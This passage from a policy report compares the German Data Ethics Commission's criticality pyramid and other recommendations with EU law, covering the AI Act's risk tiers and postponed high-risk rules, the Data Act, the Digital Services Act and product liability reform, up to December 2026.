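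The section could not work without an ordinance, which came into force only on 1 April 2025. The ordinance lets websites decide whether to work with the recognised services. A site that makes its money from tracking has little reason to accept a service that will often refuse tracking on the user's behalf. Germany thus adopted the protection the DEK wanted but did much less to ensure that the services could work in practice.

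vzbv published its second annual review in October 2021 and again found policy well behind the DEK's recommendations, although the European Commission had by then proposed the AI Act. It thought the federal government too hesitant in the negotiations and wanted it to argue for the DEK's position more firmly. Table.Media's *VZBV criticizes incomplete implementation of DEK recommendations* (2021) summed up the findings as a "mixed picture", which is somewhat kinder than vzbv's own verdict.

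The most important change on scoring came in December 2023, when the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case involving Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding about a contract. The ruling brings the GDPR closer to the protection the DEK had wanted for algorithm-driven decisions.

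### From a centre of competence to the Federal Network Agency

With the DEK's national centre of competence, a financial supervisor could have asked for help testing a credit model instead of hiring its own team.

The government did not create the centre in the years after the Opinion. It set up an observatory for AI in work and society, but vzbv found nothing in the observatory's tasks about directly supporting supervisors. By October 2021, vzbv was instead asking the government to equip the authority that Germany would need under the AI Act to do the centre's job.

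EU countries had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and Germany missed the deadline. The implementation bill that the federal cabinet adopted in February 2026 gives the main role to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. Other authorities, such as BaFin in financial services, keep their own fields, and a new coordination and competence centre within the agency would support them.

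This design is close to the one the DEK proposed more than six years earlier. The new centre is narrower because it works on the AI Act, while the DEK's centre would have covered every kind of algorithmic system, including simple scoring formulas that may not count as AI. Klaus Müller, who became the agency's president in March 2022, had represented vzbv on the DEK and led the federation when it published its evaluations.

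### The EU's data laws

The EU has regulated data trustees more thoroughly than Germany has. Under the Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, companies that arrange data sharing between others must register with an authority, stay neutral, and not use the data for their own purposes. The act also forbids people who reuse certain protected data from public bodies to identify the individuals in it. This covers a small part of what the DEK's proposed general ban would have covered.

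The Berlin think tank interface criticised the act for imposing the same rules on very different trustees and leaving them little room to succeed in the market. It preferred rules that depend on the risk of each use and on whether anyone has an incentive to offer the service. The DEK would probably have sympathised, since it had asked for rules that made trustees viable as well as honest. The European Commission's "Digital Omnibus" package, proposed in November 2025, would merge the act into the Data Act and make registration voluntary for most of these services. It would also relax the requirement to keep them separate from a company's other business.

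The Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers connected products such as the heat pump. Users can obtain the data the pump generates and have them sent to a technician of their choice. The manufacturer may use the pump's non-personal data only if a contract with the user allows it. Manufacturers must also build easy access to the data into products that come onto the market after 12 September 2026. The act gives users no general share in the profits, much as the DEK advised.

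The EU's Data Act goes further than the DEK on access, because it creates one right for connected products in every sector, while the DEK wanted to proceed cautiously and sector by sector. Both rest on a similar idea, that people who help to generate data should get rights in it without owning it. The European Law Institute's *Guide to the ALI ELI Principles for a Data Economy* (2023) cites the Opinion, so the DEK's theory did reach European legal debate. But the European Commission had been working on access to machine data since before the DEK existed, and the similarity alone does not show that the Opinion shaped the act.

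## How much of the pyramid is in the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act has the pyramid's general shape, with bans at the top and a large group of systems at the bottom that face no special rules. In between, it leaves out much of what the DEK asked for. The European Commission started with a simpler scheme in 2020 and moved closer to the DEK's over the next fourteen months, though it is hard to say how much the DEK influenced this.

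### Two classes, and Germany's objection

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* came out on 19 February 2020, four months after the Opinion. It lists the DEK's five-level system among national initiatives, with a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification scheme, and warns that the single market could fragment without a common EU approach. The European Commission treated the pyramid as a reason for an EU law, which the DEK also wanted, but not as the model for one.

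The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI proposed essentially two classes. High-risk applications would have to meet new requirements on training data, records, information for users, accuracy and human oversight. Everything else would stay under existing law, with a voluntary label for organisations.

An application would normally be high-risk only if both its sector and its particular use involved significant risks. The law would list every high-risk sector, for example healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector. A hospital's appointment software would not be high-risk, even though it belongs to a listed sector, because a fault in it rarely does serious harm. The European Commission added exceptions for uses that would be high-risk in any sector, such as recruitment and remote biometric identification (for instance, cameras that recognise faces in a crowd).

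The German federal government replied around July 2020, when it took over the Council presidency. It agreed with a risk-based approach but wanted more than two levels. It said the levels should reflect the size and likelihood of the damage, and that applications with no "Schädigungspotenzial" (potential for harm, the DEK's own term) should face no special controls. Global Government Forum's *Germany urges tightening of draft European AI regs* has an English account of the objection.

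The government also criticised the two-part test because it would miss risky uses in sectors not on the list. The government argued that if the European Commission needed exceptions from the start, the definition itself should be reconsidered. It suggested creating a register of high-risk systems, requiring incidents to be reported, giving rights to affected people, and examining whether to ban some applications.

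The German government was probably the clearest route by which the DEK could have influenced the Act. It had commissioned the Opinion, and it asked Brussels for something very like the Opinion's main idea while the European Commission was still working on its proposal. The government was bolder in Brussels than at home, where it mostly promised to examine things.

### Where the four tiers came from

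The proposal of 21 April 2021 was much closer to the pyramid. It banned a few practices, set strict requirements for high-risk systems, required some others (such as chatbots) to be transparent, and left the rest to voluntary codes. The European Commission replaced the sector test with a list of specific high-risk uses, and also counted AI in products that already needed safety checks as high-risk.

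The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) does not include the DEK in its account of the preparatory work for the Act. That account begins in 2018 with the High-Level Expert Group on AI, the Commission's own panel of 52 experts, and continues through the White Paper and the comments of more than 1,250 stakeholders.

Officials did have access to the DEK's scheme, however. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) described all five levels in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the European Commission had commissioned. They pointed out that the DEK did not use the White Paper's split between high and low risk or tie the rating to a sector. They finished the manuscript in the month of the proposal, so it may have come too late to shape the design, although officials could have seen drafts.

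The pyramid looks less unusual beside the other schemes in the same study. Canada already had a directive on automated decisions by its federal government, with four impact levels. Level III systems needed approval from a department's deputy head, and Level IV systems from the Treasury Board. Singapore's voluntary framework used a matrix of the severity and probability of harm. European officials could therefore have found examples of graded risk in several places by 2021.

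The content of the AI Act's duties more plausibly comes from the High-Level Expert Group, which published seven requirements for trustworthy AI in April 2019. They are human control, reliability and security, proper handling of data, openness about how the system works, fair treatment of people, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability for the system's results.

The White Paper lists all seven by name, and the European Commission said it had taken the group's guidelines into account in drafting the requirements for high-risk AI. Most of those requirements remain in the Act. The DEK had asked for similar things, such as logging and good data, but they could be found without the Opinion. In June 2019, four months before the Opinion, the group had also recommended that regulators distinguish classes of risk and take a precautionary approach to "unacceptable" ones, so even the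 idea of graded risk did not come only from the DEK.

Most of the Act's regulatory mechanisms come from EU product-safety law. For machines, toys, medical devices and many other products, that law sets essential requirements and leaves the technical details to European standards. The manufacturer then shows that the product complies, sometimes with the help of an outside testing body. The law also sorts medical devices into risk classes and requires more outside checking for the more dangerous ones. The Act's chapter on high-risk AI follows this pattern closely.

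Renda and colleagues compared the DEK's framework to the GDPR because both focus on individual rights and corporate accountability. The AI Act has a different focus because the European Commission added something like the DEK's pyramid to a product-safety law, and such laws deal more with manufacturers than with the people a product affects.

On this evidence, the DEK may well have helped the European Commission move from two risk classes to four, mainly through the German government, but it was one of several influences.

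### The pyramid and the Act compared

In the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system.

| | Criticality pyramid | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All algorithmic systems, including simple formulas | AI systems, plus general-purpose AI models |
| Levels | Five | Four |
| Who classifies | Left to the legislature to settle | The legislature lists high-risk uses, providers check their own systems, and authorities can correct them |
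| Approval before use | Possible from Level 3 | Mostly self-assessment, with outside assessors for some biometric systems and many products |
| Live oversight | Possible at Level 4 | None, but providers must keep logs, report serious incidents and give authorities access to data |
| Rights of affected people | Information about profiling, sometimes an explanation, and lawsuits by consumer associations and competitors | Complaints, an explanation of some decisions, and collective actions by consumer organisations |
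| Bans | Any system with untenable potential for harm | Nine listed practices |

The Act's lists make classification much easier than the DEK's criteria do. A bank doesn't have to decide if the potential harm of its credit model is "significant" or "serious", because credit scoring is on the list and there is only one high-risk class. The legislature in effect merged Levels 3 and 4, which Bitkom had found hard to tell apart.

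The Act leaves some room for judgement, since a provider may decide that its listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. The provider must document this decision and register the system. Authorities may reclassify the system and impose sanctions, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch's summary of draft EU guidelines on classification.

The Act's rules for changing the list also include an assessment similar to the DEK's. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Before adding a use, the European Commission must consider how many people it could harm, how dependent they are on the result, how much power the deployer has over them, and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. These criteria are very close to the DEK's, but the European Commission applies them to a whole category of uses, while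 the DEK meant them for individual systems.

The Act drops the most from the pyramid at Level 2, where the DEK wanted labelling, a published risk assessment and later audits for every system with some potential for harm. The Act's third tier requires only transparency, and only in certain situations. For instance, people must know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and deployers must label deepfakes. The duty to disclose chatbots applies whatever their risk, as the DEK had recommended.

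### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act's bans and transparency duties apply, but its high-risk rules do not yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which they signed on 8 July. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules would have started.

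The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans that the Omnibus added |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
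| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The banned practices listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The newest ban covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

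Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI. Companies could hardly be sure of meeting requirements whose technical details didn't exist yet. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only gave the EU more time.

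### A shop, a bank and a news feed

The DEK put an online shop that changes its prices with demand at Level 2. The AI Act places no duties on such a shop, because pricing goods is not on the list of high-risk uses. The same is true if the shop starts to set prices by customer profile, unless the software manipulates or exploits customers badly enough to fall under a ban. Since May 2022, EU consumer law has required online shops to tell customers when an automated system has personalised a price, but it deliberately excludes prices that only follow demand. Customers offered personalised prices therefore get a notice but no published risk assessment, even from a dominant platform that might have reached Level 3 on the DEK's criteria.

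Credit scoring gets much stricter treatment. The provider must manage risks, check data quality, keep records and make human oversight possible. A bank that uses the system must assess its effects on fundamental rights and tell applicants about it. These duties apply even if a loan officer signs every decision, so the Act covers the algorithm-driven decisions that worried the DEK. But no authority has to approve the system first. On the DEK's criteria, a dominant credit bureau would be a good candidate for Level 4 because borrowers can't avoid it, and it might have had to publish the factors it uses and their weights. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were glad of the extra time the delay gave them.

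The relevant law for the news feed is the Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. The European Parliament wanted to add the recommendation systems of very large social networks to the AI Act's high-risk list, but negotiators dropped the proposal. Under the Digital Services Act, every online platform must explain the main factors in its recommendations. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year how their systems affect elections and public debate, reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit, and give approved researchers access to data.

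This is fairly close to what the DEK wanted for systems that affect society as a whole, and it covers algorithms that are not AI. The DEK wanted gatekeepers to offer a balanced selection of posts, but the Digital Services Act requires the largest services to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, which is nearer to Bitkom's suggestion. It also does not require a licence, the strongest measure the DEK had asked the government to examine.

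### Models without a fixed use

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models has no counterpart in the pyramid. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The Council and the European Parliament added rules for them during the negotiations. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

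The DEK's method doesn't fit such models well. It rates a system by the decision it influences and the people it affects, but one language model may write birthday poems for one customer and sort job applications for another. Assessors could rate each use separately, but a dangerous flaw in the model would reappear in thousands of those systems. The DEK finished its work three years before ChatGPT came out, so it could hardly have been expected to foresee this.

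### Wendehorst's list of differences

In *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (July 2021), Wendehorst compared the proposal with the DEK's position. Her first reaction was largely positive. She found that the European Commission had taken up many of the DEK's points, including the risk-based approach, a broad notion of AI and supervision by sectoral authorities. But she warned that a similar pyramid in similar colours should not hide "very important differences". The Act changed a good deal before its adoption in 2024, so her comparison needs checking against the final text.

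The Act's final definition of AI is further from the DEK's broad approach than the proposal's was. The proposal covered a wide range of statistical and rule-based methods. The final definition requires a system to infer how to generate its output, which excludes software that only follows rules written by humans. A bank that rejects applicants using a fixed points table may therefore fall outside the Act, although the DEK saw no ethical difference for the applicant between the two kinds of system.

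Wendehorst's objection to the sectoral approach still largely holds. The Act is one law for the whole economy, but it lists high-risk uses by area, and the European Commission can add new uses only within the existing areas. Her objection to self-assessment holds too. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor, and their providers can often avoid this by following European standards.

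She also saw little concern for consumers and society in the proposal, which the legislature improved in this respect. The proposal banned manipulation only if it caused physical or psychological harm, and she asked about economic decisions and voting. The final ban covers any significant harm, which can include financial harm. The ban on social scoring now also covers private companies. She was puzzled that emotion recognition was missing from the high-risk list, and it is now included where it isn't banned outright. The list also includes systems for pricing life and health insurance and for influencing elections, but not ordinary consumer uses such as retail pricing.

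The proposal gave affected people no right to an explanation. Article 86 now gives them one if a deployer relies on a listed high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, so it covers more than the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions, much as the DEK wanted. It will probably have little effect before December 2027, when the rules that define high-risk systems start to apply.

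Her last complaint, about individual rights and private enforcement, is partly out of date. Anyone may now complain to the supervisory authority, but the Act does not guarantee them a decision on their own case. The Act also amends Directive 2020/1828, the EU's law on collective actions for consumers, as indicated by its full title in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Consumer organisations can therefore sue over breaches that harm consumers' collective interests, which is close to the DEK's Recommendation 64. The Act itself gives individuals no right to compensation.

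### Liability

The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Germany's Data Ethics Commission rejected this, and the European Commission never proposed it. The idea has little merit, because a robot has no money of its own to pay for the damage.

The DEK's positive proposals did less well. It wanted a company that uses an autonomous system to be liable for it roughly as it would be for an employee. In 2021 the European Commission was considering strict liability for operators of some AI systems, possibly with compulsory insurance. The AI Liability Directive it proposed in September 2022 would only have made it easier to obtain evidence and to prove that someone's fault had caused the harm. Many governments and companies thought even this went too far. The Commission announced in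 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so that October.

The revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so victims can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective system without proving fault. EU countries must apply it to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. Someone injured by a faulty care robot will therefore have a better claim than before, but an applicant wrongly refused a loan will still have to rely on the GDPR, anti-discrimination law or national liability rules.
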